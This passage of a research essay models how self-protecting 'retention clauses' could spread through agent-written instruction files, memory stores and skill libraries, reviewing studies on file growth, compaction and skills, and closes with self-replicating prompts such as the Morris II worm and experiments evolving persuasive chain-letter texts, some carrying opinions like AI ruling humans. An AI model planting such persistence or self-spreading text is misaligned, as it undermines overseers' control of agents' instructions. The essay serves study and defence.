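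Take one kind of clause and follow it from one clean-up of the pool to the next, a period called a cycle here. In each cycle agents write m new clauses of this kind. They also make b copies of each existing clause, for instance when they start a new file from an old one or reuse a sentence in a new note. The curator deletes a share d of the clauses. If the pool has N clauses of this kind now, one cycle later it has

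N + m + bN − dN

The number stops changing when the m arrivals exactly replace the net loss, (d − b)N, which happens at

N = m/(d − b)

If agents write 100 clauses a cycle and never copy any, and the curator deletes 10% of the pool each cycle, the pool settles at 100/0.10, or 1,000 clauses. It settles only if the deletion rate, d, is higher than the copying rate, b. If copying outpaces deletion, the pool keeps growing. Han, Molchanov and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Population Processes with Immigration*, derive both results for populations with births, deaths and a steady stream of immigrants.

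Suppose that one in every 100 new clauses has retention wording, which cuts a clause's risk of deletion from 10% to 5% a cycle. Agents copy both kinds of clause at the same rate. The table shows where the numbers settle for three rates of copying.

| Copies per clause per cycle | Ordinary clauses | Clauses with retention wording | Share with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99/0.10 = 990 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 2.0% |
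| 0.04 | 99/0.06 = 1,650 | 1/0.01 = 100 | 5.7% |
| 0.06 | 99/0.04 = 2,475 | grow by 1% a cycle without limit | approaches 100% |

Without copying, halving the deletion rate only doubles the number of protected clauses. Copying magnifies the effect, because the number of clauses depends on the gap between the deletion and copying rates. When the copying rate is 4%, that gap is six percentage points for ordinary clauses and one for protected ones, so protection multiplies the number of clauses by six. At 6%, agents copy protected clauses faster than the curator deletes them, while the curator still deletes ordinary clauses faster than agents copy them.

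So retention alone gives protected clauses a bounded gain, and to take over the pool they must also be copied. The exception is a curator that never deletes protected clauses. Their number would then rise by one every cycle even without copying, and after 990 cycles it would equal the number of ordinary clauses. The retention clause doesn't need to include an instruction to copy, because agents might copy whole files for their own reasons, protected clauses included.

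No real file can grow without limit. If the curator makes room by cutting additional clauses at random, protected clauses in the 6% case would settle at about 80% of a pool with room for 10,000 clauses and about 35% of one with room for 3,000. In a pool with room for 1,000, their share would be 2%, because the curator would cut existing clauses to fit 100 new ones each cycle before protection made much difference. Even if the plea also halved the risk from these extra cuts, the share in the smallest pool would stay under 5%.

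The harmless case and the takeover are also hard to tell apart in the early cycles. If the pool starts empty, the share of protected clauses after 50 cycles is 1.8% without copying, 2.4% with copying at 4% and 2.9% with copying at 6%. At 6% copying, the protected clauses need about 330 cycles to become as numerous as the ordinary ones, which is 11 months if the curator cleans up every day and more than six years if it does so weekly. By comparison, the "It works" postscript gained on its rivals by roughly 11% a week.

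The number of protected clauses would also vary by chance. In the 4% case, it would typically differ from its average of 100 by about 22, according to a formula from Han and colleagues. A single planted clause would be even less predictable. With copying at 6%, deletion at 5% and no new arrivals of its kind, the clause and all its copies would still die out five times in six.

### The Price equation

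In a real pool nobody would know m, b and d in advance. An observer would see the share of some wording change from one version of the files to the next and would have to work out why. Biologists use an equation for this purpose that George Price published in the early 1970s:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any feature expressed as a number. For retention wording, z is 1 if a clause has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of clauses with the wording, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one cycle. The fitness of a clause, w, is the number of clauses at the end of the cycle that come from it, including the clause itself if it is still there, and w̄ is the average fitness.

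*Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (Duthie and Luque, 2025) derives the equation from a count of births and deaths, defining fitness as births minus deaths plus one. A clause that stays in the file without being copied has a fitness of 1, the same as a clause that agents copy once before the curator deletes it, so selection can favour a text that persists without being copied.

The first term on the right, the covariance of w and z, measures selection. It is positive if clauses with the wording leave more successors than clauses without it. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average fitness between clauses with and without the feature, where p is the share that has it. The second term measures transmission, the average change in the feature between a clause and its successors, weighted by how many successors each clause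 leaves. It is zero if nobody alters the wording and negative if rewriting tends to remove it.

*The 'algebra of evolution'* applies the same reasoning to body mass in a wild bird population. Average mass could rise because light birds died or because the survivors gained weight, and the equation separates these two effects.

In the model without copying, the settled pool has 20 protected clauses among 1,010, or 1.98%. Average fitness is 0.95 for protected clauses, 0.90 for ordinary ones and 0.901 overall. The selection term is 0.0198 × 0.9802 × 0.05, or 0.00097. If nobody changes any wording, the protected share rises by 0.00097/0.901, or 0.11 percentage points, to 2.09%. A direct count gives the same share, since 19 of the remaining 910 clauses have the protective wording.

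Suppose the curator also rewrites the clauses it keeps and happens to drop the protective wording from one protected clause in twenty. The transmission term is then −0.00094, which almost exactly cancels the gain from selection. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats this balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission as a general pattern.

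This form of the equation covers only clauses that descend from earlier ones. Duthie and Luque point out that arrivals from outside need an additional term. In the example without rewriting, 100 new clauses arrive, one of them with the wording, and lower the share from 2.09% back to 1.98%. Selection raises the share in every cycle and the new clauses lower it again, so an observer who tracked only the overall share would see no change and might conclude that the curator ignored the wording.

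Some researchers consider the equation trivial because it follows from definitions alone. *Price's equation made clear* agrees that it is an identity and makes no prediction, but argues that the criticism misunderstands how people use it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which works through an example with songs that people learn from one another, grants that the next generation may have quite different covariances. So the equation can't forecast a takeover. The model can, but only if its rates stay constant, and that is a strong assumption for a pool whose curator might be a different AI model next month.

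The written rules of an online community are probably the closest human parallel to an instruction pool, and *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) uses the equation to analyse how such rules change. It calls the covariance "selective" and the second term "stochastic", but these labels can mislead. A curator who always softens strong language changes clauses systematically, yet that effect belongs to the second term. Chance can also affect the first term if a few protected clauses happen to survive one clean-up.

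### Useful, or only next to something useful?

The selection term measures how strongly a trait is associated with fitness. *Price's equation made clear* explains that selection favours a trait insofar as it goes together with higher fitness, whatever the reason. A clause can therefore become common because it appears in instructions that are copied for other reasons, like the name "Fairchild" in the luck letters, even if the curator pays no attention to it.

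For example, agents might add "always keep this" mostly to clauses that are important. The table uses a hypothetical pool of 1,000 clauses, 100 of which contain that phrase, and two curators. One curator judges clauses only by their usefulness, and the other only by whether they contain the phrase.

| Clauses | Number | Deleted by the curator who judges usefulness | Deleted by the curator who obeys the plea |
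|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with the wording | 80 | 4% | 6% |
| Useful, without it | 420 | 4% | 9.3% |
| Not useful, with the wording | 20 | 14% | 6% |
| Not useful, without it | 480 | 14% | 9.3% |
| All with the wording | 100 | 6% | 6% |
| All without it | 900 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The bottom two rows are the same for both curators. In either case, 94 of the 910 remaining clauses contain the plea, so its share rises from 10% to 10.3%, and the selection term is 0.003. The curators differ only in the upper rows, where the first treats useful clauses alike whether or not they contain the plea.

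If u is 1 for a useful clause and 0 for any other, the fitness of a clause is roughly a constant plus g × u plus k × z, where g is the advantage of being useful and k the advantage of the wording itself. The selection term then splits in two:

Cov(w, z) = g × Cov(u, z) + k × Var(z)

The first part is selection for task usefulness, which makes the wording more common only because it tends to appear in useful clauses. The second part is selection for being kept. For the first curator, g is 0.10, k is 0, and the covariance of usefulness and wording is 0.03, which gives 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003. For the second, g is 0, k is 0.033, and the variance of z is 0.09, which gives 0.033 × 0.09, or about 0.003.

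The two curators' results would diverge later. If no new clauses arrived and agents copied every clause equally often, the first curator would end up with almost only useful clauses, of which 80 in 500, or 16%, have the wording. The share with the wording would then stop rising, whereas under the second curator it would keep rising towards 100%. A rider's link to useful text limits how much it can gain, and it stops gaining if the curator shortens notes to their useful parts.

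To use this split, an observer has to measure usefulness separately, which is hard. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that an agent's overall success at its tasks doesn't show what any single memory contributed. It proposes returning to the decision from which the agent drew the memory and checking how the memory changes the agent's choice there. A memory can strengthen the agent's preference for an action without changing its top choice, so counting changed decisions would miss part of the memory's influence.

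*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that curators who select only for task performance will preferentially keep whatever helps with tasks, including entries that an attacker has planted, and will gradually lose notes that matter only for safety. This is mostly inference, since the survey also finds relatively little research on direct attacks on this stage. The same logic applies to riders. If someone attaches "never remove this section" to a good tip about databases, a curator who judges the section by results will keep both.

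### The conditions and their signs

Several lists of conditions for evolution among AI systems already exist. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) gives three: agents affect one another through their decisions, the text files that guide them change, and successful agents can spread their changed files. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators look for five properties, including the ability to create new instances autonomously and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Those two properties matter if whole agents are to multiply, but a clause in a shared file can spread without them.

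For a pool to favour retention clauses, five conditions seem necessary, and each should leave traces that somebody could look for.

**Variation.** Some clauses must have retention wording while others lack it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whole models, which do not evolve if they replicate by copying their own files, because the copies are perfect. To find out how often retention wording arises by itself, researchers could have agents write notes for an empty pool and count how many contain it. That share corresponds to the 1% in the model.

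Repeating the same count over time would expose a different process that looks like selection. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) contrasts an "ordinary" agent, which continues text as the existing corpus suggests, with a "lookahead" agent, which favours continuations likely to meet some acceptance criterion. A lookahead agent that expected the curator to spare notes with a plea would put pleas in its notes from the start. The wording would then spread through m, and its share among brand-new clauses would rise.

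**Clauses must be inherited with few errors.** Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for agents to reload it, influences their behaviour, and can reach future agents or versions of the system. A takeover also requires accurate copying. In the 6% case, protected clauses gain only 1% a cycle. That growth would stop if one copy in six lost the protective wording, because the effective copying rate would drop to 5%. It would also stop if rewriting removed the wording from 1% of the existing clauses per cycle. A curator that paraphrases the whole file at every clean-up would almost certainly remove more than that.

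A clause shows good inheritance when it stays the same through many versions of a file while the clauses around it change. Asking for exact copies can help, at least in experiments. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mind Viruses* when they passed texts that made this request along chains of 20 agents. Checking for inheritance in a working pool requires a record of which clause came from which, and such records are easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose merging step silently dropped information about where notes came from, including each note's support count. Its developers now compare total support before and after every merge. They also carry over word for word any lesson that the model fails to cover in a merge, which is sensible but would let an overlooked retention clause through unchanged.

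**The curator must read the clause and be influenced by it.** A rule that deletes the oldest entries fails this condition because it never reads them. A person or a model might meet it. A direct test would give the same curator many files, half with a retention clause attached to a particular note and half with a neutral sentence of equal length, and compare how often the note survives. If the true deletion rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 notes of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running this trial with a model as curator would cost little.

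**Weak pruning by usefulness.** If a stricter curator deletes 30% of useless clauses a cycle, and the plea again halves the risk, then with copying at 6% the protected clauses would still shrink by 9% a cycle without new arrivals, so their numbers stay bounded. Cuadros and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, "ungoverned persistence", in which memories become permanent without anyone evaluating them. In the one multi-agent system they document, such a memory file contained three false entries, plausible enough to stay there until a later audit. They don't report what share of the entries were false, because nobody had counted them all. The sign of weak pruning would be clauses with no measurable effect on any task lasting about as long as clauses that help.

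Researchers disagree about how often human oversight provides strong pruning. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems selfish drives. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, respond that people choose which systems to keep, so the process is more like domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. This weakness also applies to instruction pools, though less than to the AI systems they discuss. A person who keeps whichever file gets the best results also keeps every rider in it, but that person can open and read a text file, unlike a model's weights.

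**The pool has to last for many generations.** A 1% gain takes about 70 cycles to double the number of protected clauses, so a project that ends after a few weeks, or an engineer who starts again with an empty file, would cut the process short. The effect would show up as a difference between old and new clauses. In the model without copying, the protective wording appears in 1% of new clauses, about 3% of those that have lasted 20 cycles and about 13% of those that have lasted 50. The overall share is still only 2% because few clauses get that old, so comparing clauses by age is a much more sensitive test than measuring the overall share.

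The comparison has to be between equally useful clauses, since otherwise riders would produce the same pattern. It also has to allow for changes in what agents write. If last year's model often wrote "never delete" and this year's doesn't, old clauses will contain the phrase more often even if curators ignored it. Following a single batch of clauses from the day agents wrote them avoids this problem, provided that the count includes clauses that didn't survive, as with the petitions.

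Researchers would also need to rule out chance, as with the Facebook texts. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014) uses random copying, or drift, as the baseline that any claim of selection has to beat. Random copying explains the spread of baby names and some pottery designs reasonably well, so it might also explain why a phrase becomes popular in a pool of notes. A single pool can't distinguish drift from selection. If researchers started 20 pools from the same notes, drift would raise the share of retention wording in some and lower it in others, whereas a curator that followed the wording would raise it in nearly all of them.

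## Do the files, skills and prompts that agents write meet those conditions?

Curators of agent-written text range from developers who delete lines by hand to programs that compare scores without reading the text. A retention clause can influence only a curator that reads it, so its effect depends on who or what removes text from the pool. The table lists the main kinds of pool.

| Pool | Who writes | How text disappears | How text multiplies |
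|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files | Developers and their coding agents | Somebody deletes a line or rewrites the file | Rarely, since most projects with two such files link them |
| Memory stores | A model, during or after its work | A model summarises, merges or deletes, sometimes because of a size limit | Parts of old notes pass into new summaries |
| Skill libraries | Models and people | A model rewrites a skill that has failed | People and agents install the skill elsewhere |
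| Optimized prompts and programs | A model proposes new versions | A score rejects a version | The winning version becomes the starting point for others |

### Instruction files grow until somebody starts again

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code starts work on a software project by reading a file of standing instructions, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The file might contain the test command, style rules and a list of folders to leave alone. Both developers and agents add to it.

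Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced individual instructions through the histories of such files in 1,867 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A program split every saved version of a file into individual instructions and looked for each one in the next version, allowing for small changes of wording. On a hand-checked sample, it made no false matches and missed about 7% of the true ones. The study recorded 247,694 instruction lifetimes.

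On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life, and the median file ended up with 39. Of the 125,270 instructions that disappeared, 67% were lost in single edits that removed at least three quarters of a file, and the rest in smaller edits. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller sample of 100 edits classified by hand, of which 66 added text and 32 modified existing instructions.

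The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually. Chakrabarti's best-fitting curve puts the risk at the a-th edit after the instruction arrived at about

0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

The chance of an instruction being individually deleted is 5.8% at the first edit, 2.4% at the fifth and 0.8% at the tenth. If it keeps falling along the same curve, 74.5% of instructions would never be individually deleted.

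Chakrabarti argues that maintainers forget why an instruction is there. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one might break something if nobody remembers its purpose. The data fit this better than the rival explanations. If instructions mostly disappeared because they had gone out of date, the risk of deletion should rise with age, but it falls. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did, which makes sense if the author remembers the reason. This evidence is only correlational.

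If most lines survive anyway, a request to keep a line can add little to its chance of survival. A clause that prevented every individual deletion would raise a line's chance of surviving such deletions from 74.5% to 100%, a gain of about a third.

Wording could matter more in mass rewrites. Chakrabarti counted 1,077 of them, which removed a median of 52 instructions and added 12. In 31% of them the file ended up empty, so no wording could have saved an instruction. In many of the others somebody had to choose what to keep, and a line marked as permanent might have had a better chance of surviving. The histories are public, so this could be tested with little effort by counting how often such lines survived.

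Giving a reason does go with survival. Only 0.9% of the instructions did so, using a phrase such as "because" or "so that", but files that had ever contained such a phrase went through a third fewer mass rewrites than other files of the same size and age. Perhaps a reason makes people hesitate before throwing a file away, or perhaps developers who write down reasons also look after their files better and don't need to start again.

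The files grew back after a mass rewrite. In 52 files with long enough histories, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per edit before the rewrite and 4.8% per edit after it. Rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that were later restored. Chakrabarti suspects that some of the deleted instructions had been preventing failures, and that maintainers wrote them again when the failures returned. A retention clause such as "keep this line word for word" would not come back in this way, because deleting it causes no failure.

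Projects also rarely copy these files internally. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found 2,388 projects with both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md, and in about 72% of them one file points to the other, so there is only one text to maintain. Since 18 September 2026 Claude Code has automatically read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md, which removes one reason for having two files. Where projects have files in different formats, the files look more separately written than copied. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) scored the overlap between pairs of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files from 0 to 1 and found a median of 0.93 for topics but only 0.27 for headings.

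### When a model does the pruning

Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which one model, the maintainer, kept the list of instructions and another model answered questions by following it. Each trial had two or three hidden requirements, such as a certain number of sentences. After each round, a program reported failures in vague terms, for example that the word count was off, and the maintainer could then add or delete instructions.

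After 51 rounds, the lists were on average 211% longer than they needed to be. In another version of the experiment, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it, and the answering model never saw these comments. Those lists were only 1.4% longer than needed, and the answers met 44% of the hidden requirements in both versions.

One control condition matters more for retention clauses. Some maintainers saw comments from a different trial, unrelated to the instructions beside them. Over 15 rounds their lists still shrank to about the minimum length, while lists without comments were 56% too long. However, the answers met fewer requirements than with the right comments. So irrelevant text next to an instruction can change whether a model deletes it. Here it led to more deletion, but the comments didn't ask the maintainer to keep anything, so the experiment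 can't show what a request to keep an instruction would do.

Stronger models kept more clutter. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.7 times as many instructions as the benchmark's own list, Claude Sonnet 5 had 3.1 times as many, and Claude Opus 5 had 6.7 times as many. These figures come from a single run with small tasks, but they don't suggest that better models will remove useless lines.

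Other systems give a model more specific powers. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model reads a stretch of conversation together with up to 20 related memories that the system has fetched. The model then updates the memories by following a few "memory skills", which are written directions for handling them. The initial skills are insert, update, delete and skip.

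If a fetched memory contained a request never to delete it, the model would read the request just when it could delete the memory. A memory the system didn't fetch would presumably be safe from deletion whatever its wording, because the model would not see it.

The memory skills change more slowly. Every 100 training steps, another model reviews the worst failures and makes up to three edits to them. The system saves the best-performing set of skills and goes back to it if performance drops. This would remove a clause that lowered performance, but not one that had no effect.

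*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for the agent's main tasks. Each skill has a utility score, the share of its uses that succeeded. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill was most responsible and rewrites it. If that skill has already had enough trials and its score is below a threshold, the model looks for a fundamentally different approach instead. The system then generates a test for the rewritten skill and restores the old version if the new one fails.

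This procedure never removes a skill from the library. A skill stays unchanged after a success, so a useless line in it survives without a retention clause. Such a clause could matter only after a failure, when the rewriting model reads the whole skill and decides what to change. The model's job is to add safeguards or alternative strategies for the failure, so it has little reason to remove an unrelated line.

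*Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (Kang, 2026) describes a working system that limits the part of memory the agent always sees to 1,024 characters, so the agent has to compress or replace old entries to add new ones. The invented line "Keep this line word for word whenever you shorten or reorganise this file" would use 74 characters, or 7% of the space, and a curator looking for something to cut would probably notice it. The system's more detailed records have no such limit, and the historical ones only accumulate.

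### When a score decides

An optimizer is a program that tries many versions of a text and keeps the ones that perform best. It compares results without reading the text, so a retention clause can't directly influence which versions it keeps.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *MemCodex*, give an unusually explicit rule for this. They use it to evolve the code that manages an agent's memory, but the same rule could work for prompts. A model changes one part of the code, and the system puts the same questions to the old and new versions. It accepts the new version only if all of the following are true:

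- The agent reads no more text per question than before.
- The agent's accuracy is no lower.
- Either the accuracy has risen by more than chance would explain, or the agent reads less text.

Suppose a new version adds a line that makes the agent read 20 more tokens (words or parts of words) for every question without changing its answers. That version fails on the first point. If the line is already there, a version without it passes on all three. This rule therefore works against any text that only takes up space, as long as the agent has to read it to answer. A rule based only on accuracy would let the line stay.

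The score is still only used to choose between proposed versions. In Wang and Liu's system, a model reads the existing code and the record of failed attempts before it suggests a change. A note saying that one part must not change might lead the model to work on something else, and then no version without the note would be scored. The same would be true of any prompt optimizer in which a model reads the old versions before writing new ones.

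### Does marking a line as important save it?

The closest available test comes from research on compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the system has a model summarise it and replaces the original with the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to "side constraints", which are user instructions that apply throughout a session, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm".

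They inserted 15 such constraints into long transcripts of about 100,000 tokens and used another model to check whether each constraint was still in the summary. On average, only 17% survived. They then repeated the test with each constraint preceded by "This is an important constraint:", by "For the rest of this session", or by both. The table gives the share that survived in transcripts of an agent using tools, for three combinations of summarising model and prompt.

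| Summariser | Plain | Marked as important | Marked as lasting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with Anthropic's prompt | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt | 9.1% | 22.0% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt | 24.4% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

A few extra words claiming importance more than doubled the survival rate for two of the three summarisers. They made no difference to two methods that don't use a language model, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that filters out individual words. This is direct evidence that a claim of importance can affect what a model keeps in a summary.

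The advantage is smaller over many clean-ups. If every clean-up were a compaction like the one in the middle row, and agents never copied clauses, the previous section's model gives a steady number of plain clauses equal to 1/0.909, or 1.10, times the number added each cycle. For clauses marked as important, the multiple would be 1/0.78, or 1.28. The marking would therefore make a clause only about 17% more common than its share of new text, because nearly everything disappears within a cycle or two. Marked clauses would grow without limit only if agents made more than 0.78 copies of each one every cycle.

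Editing an instruction file is different from summarising 100,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues shortened the transcripts to 10,000 tokens, the survival rate of constraints in the same kind of transcript reached about 90%, and a 39-line file is much shorter than that. Their test also used instructions from a user, which a model might take more seriously than a note by an earlier agent. The constraint was marked as important, not as something the summariser must keep. An experiment with a real instruction file and the words "do not remove" would be a better test of a retention clause.

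Summaries also seem to drop some kinds of instruction more often than others. Wang and colleagues found that constraints on how the agent should reach an answer survived least often. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar result from real sessions between users and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. "Keep this line word for word" is an instruction about how to work, so it would probably be among the first instructions lost unless the summariser followed it.

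Some proposed remedies would protect a retention clause. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any constraint in the user's messages to a separate list, which the system attached to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. Anything the small model recognised as a constraint would be kept, whatever the summariser left out. The small model read only the user's messages, so it would not copy an agent's own notes, but a similar tool for memory files could easily pick up a retention clause.

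### How faithfully do models copy?

Instruction files pass on their text about as accurately as photocopied luck letters. A file doesn't change between edits, and an agent that adds a line normally leaves the others alone, so a clause can pass through dozens of versions unchanged. Chakrabarti's data fits this: over the life of a file, the number of instructions tripled while their average length rose by at most about 10%.

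Summaries lose much more. If only 17% of clauses survive each compaction, a clause would need a copying advantage of nearly six to one just to persist. The "It works" postscript needed only to offset damage in perhaps 3% of copies per generation.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested whether summaries distort what they keep. Researchers put 2,000 facts about drugs (111,000 characters) into a session with Claude, had them compressed to about 3,000 characters, and then asked about 20 randomly chosen facts. The model answered eight questions correctly, gave no wrong answers, and said it no longer had the information for the other 12.

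Twenty questions are too few to show that distortion is rare, since a model that got one fact in ten wrong would still have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes. Eight correct answers is also surprisingly high, because if 40% of the 2,000 facts had survived, the summary would have had fewer than four characters for each surviving fact. Perhaps the facts followed patterns that a short rule could describe, or the model already knew some of them from its training. In either case the model would be rebuilding facts rather than copying them, like Sperber's subjects who drew a star from memory.

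A retention clause works better when it is copied than when it is rebuilt. A summariser might turn "keep this line word for word whenever you shorten this file" into "keep key lines", which would no longer protect any particular line. A transmission chain, where each model rewrites the text it received from the one before, would measure this better. Papadopoulos and colleagues used such chains, but their texts included instructions to copy them exactly, so the results don't show how an ordinary note would change.

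### Do the texts that survive help?

Agents follow instruction files, but the files do little to help them succeed at their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular software projects and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. The agents attempted each task with no file and with a model-written file, and they also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

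Files written by models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, neither a statistically significant change, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also have been chance, but they did significantly better than the files written by models. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in a smaller test with two agents, 17 tasks and 288 runs. That test could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

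Both studies measured whether the agent's code worked, so a file might still be useful for making agents follow a project's conventions, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using it for that. They also found that agents generally followed the file's instructions. For example, agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents this obedient would probably also follow an instruction in the same file not to edit it, although the study didn't test that.

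The contrast between good and bad text is clearer for skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, each with skills that people had selected and checked. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. On three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting each task, and its success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. The agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, spent effort on writing that they could have used for the task, or followed confident but wrong advice.

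*SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier release of the same benchmark put the loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. Agents' own skills didn't help in either release. Skills did help when they had been selected or improved. *Skill∞* (2026) reports success rates on SkillsBench of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with self-written ones, 56.4% with human-selected ones and 60.7% with ones that an automatic optimizer had improved.

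These results suggest that if nobody tests a pool of skills, agents would keep adding text that makes their successors worse. The outlook is better for a pool with measured results. But in *Memento-Skills* the judge compares the agent's answer with the known correct answer, which rarely exists for real work. Without one, a curator has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether a user complained.

Careless pruning can also remove useful text. Chakrabarti took 11 real projects in which somebody had rewritten the instruction file. Two models judged how well an agent followed the project's requirements with each version. Agents met 42.1% of the requirements with the original file and 37.5% with the rewritten one, which was 75% shorter. When a model pruned the original file without comments explaining the instructions, it removed 6% of the text, and agents then met 37.6% of the requirements. When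 a model had comments giving the reason for each instruction, reconstructed from the project's history, it removed 17% and agents met 44.2%. So deleting useless text requires knowing why it was written, which most files don't record.

### The conditions one by one

The table gives a verdict for each condition set out in the previous section. "Unknown" means that the studies described here don't settle it.

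| Condition | Instruction files | Memory summaries | Skill libraries | Texts chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some clauses have retention wording | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clauses pass on with few errors | Met | Not met in long sessions | Met until a rewrite | Met for the winning version |
| The curator reads the clause and responds to it | Probably met | Met, but the effect is limited | Unknown | Not met when the score decides |
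| Pruning by usefulness is weak | Met | Unknown | Depends on whether anyone tests the skills | Not met |
| The pool lasts for many generations | Mostly not met yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some pools will contain retention wording, such as "never delete", because people have good reasons to use it. Chakrabarti recommends exempting instructions that matter for safety from automatic deletion, and an obvious way to do this is to mark them. But none of these studies measured how often agents add such wording on their own. A keyword search like the one that found reasons in 0.9% of instructions could give a first estimate.

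Accurate inheritance is the condition that instruction files meet most clearly, but a clause must also be copied to take over. Most projects have one real instruction file, so a clause in it has few chances to multiply. A clause in a skill has more, because a skill is a folder of files that anyone can install in another project. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in public collections. If a retention clause were attached to a popular skill, each installation would copy the clause too, which is how the surname Fairchild spread.

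Of the conditions, the curator's response has the most direct evidence but also the greatest uncertainty. Language models kept constraints more often when they were marked as important, and they followed most instructions in project files, but these results come from summaries of long sessions and from coding tasks. A person who rewrites a whole file might ignore a retention clause or even find it suspicious. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* found that the main author of an AGENTS.md had written 96% of it on average, so whoever rewrites the file often knows best what its lines are for. That share probably includes lines that an agent wrote under the developer's account.

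Pruning by usefulness is weak in instruction files, where old lines are hardly ever deleted one at a time and mass rewrites remove good and bad lines together. It is also weak in at least some memory systems. In the one Kang describes, only one of the four ways of writing to memory went through the log that compares a change's expected effect with its actual effect. Summaries remove far more text, but not necessarily the least useful text.

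Most instruction files have not been through enough generations for a takeover. Chakrabarti's figure for average growth covers 19,267 edits in 1,576 projects, or about 12 edits per project, while the takeover in the previous section's example took about 330 cycles. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed and another 23% had changed only once, but that study came only two months after the format became a standard. An agent that tidies its memory every night would go through cycles much faster.

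## What happened when researchers evolved self-spreading instructions among agents?

The notes and skills described so far contain instructions to do something, or at most to keep the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested texts that also contain instructions to pass them on, which makes them chain letters by VanArsdale's definition. A language model wrote the candidates, and the researchers tried them on agents, kept the ones that spread best and had the model revise them. Some of the resulting texts were still spreading after being passed between agents 20 times, but a one-paragraph warning stopped nearly all of them.

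In earlier experiments, software had mostly done the copying, whereas in the 2026 study an agent had to be persuaded to copy the text. In 2024 researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built "Morris II", a worm named after one that hit the internet in 1988. According to Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, it spread through AI services using a self-replicating prompt, and the researchers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that replicate across connected agents much as a computer virus does. These attacks used shared memory that stores incoming text word for word, so the text was copied whether or not any agent found it convincing.

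### Six agents on one project

One of the two settings is a simulated software team. Six agents share a folder, take coding tasks from a queue and work for 30 turns each. They can send each other private messages, and each keeps a memory file. The exception is the agent with the test text in its standing instructions, which has no memory file and can only send messages.

Each text carried an opinion. Some opinions were mostly benign, such as concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems. Others were clearly harmful, such as that AI should rule over humans or that one country should dominate the world. For the opinion about one country dominating, the researchers averaged results for China, the United States and Germany.

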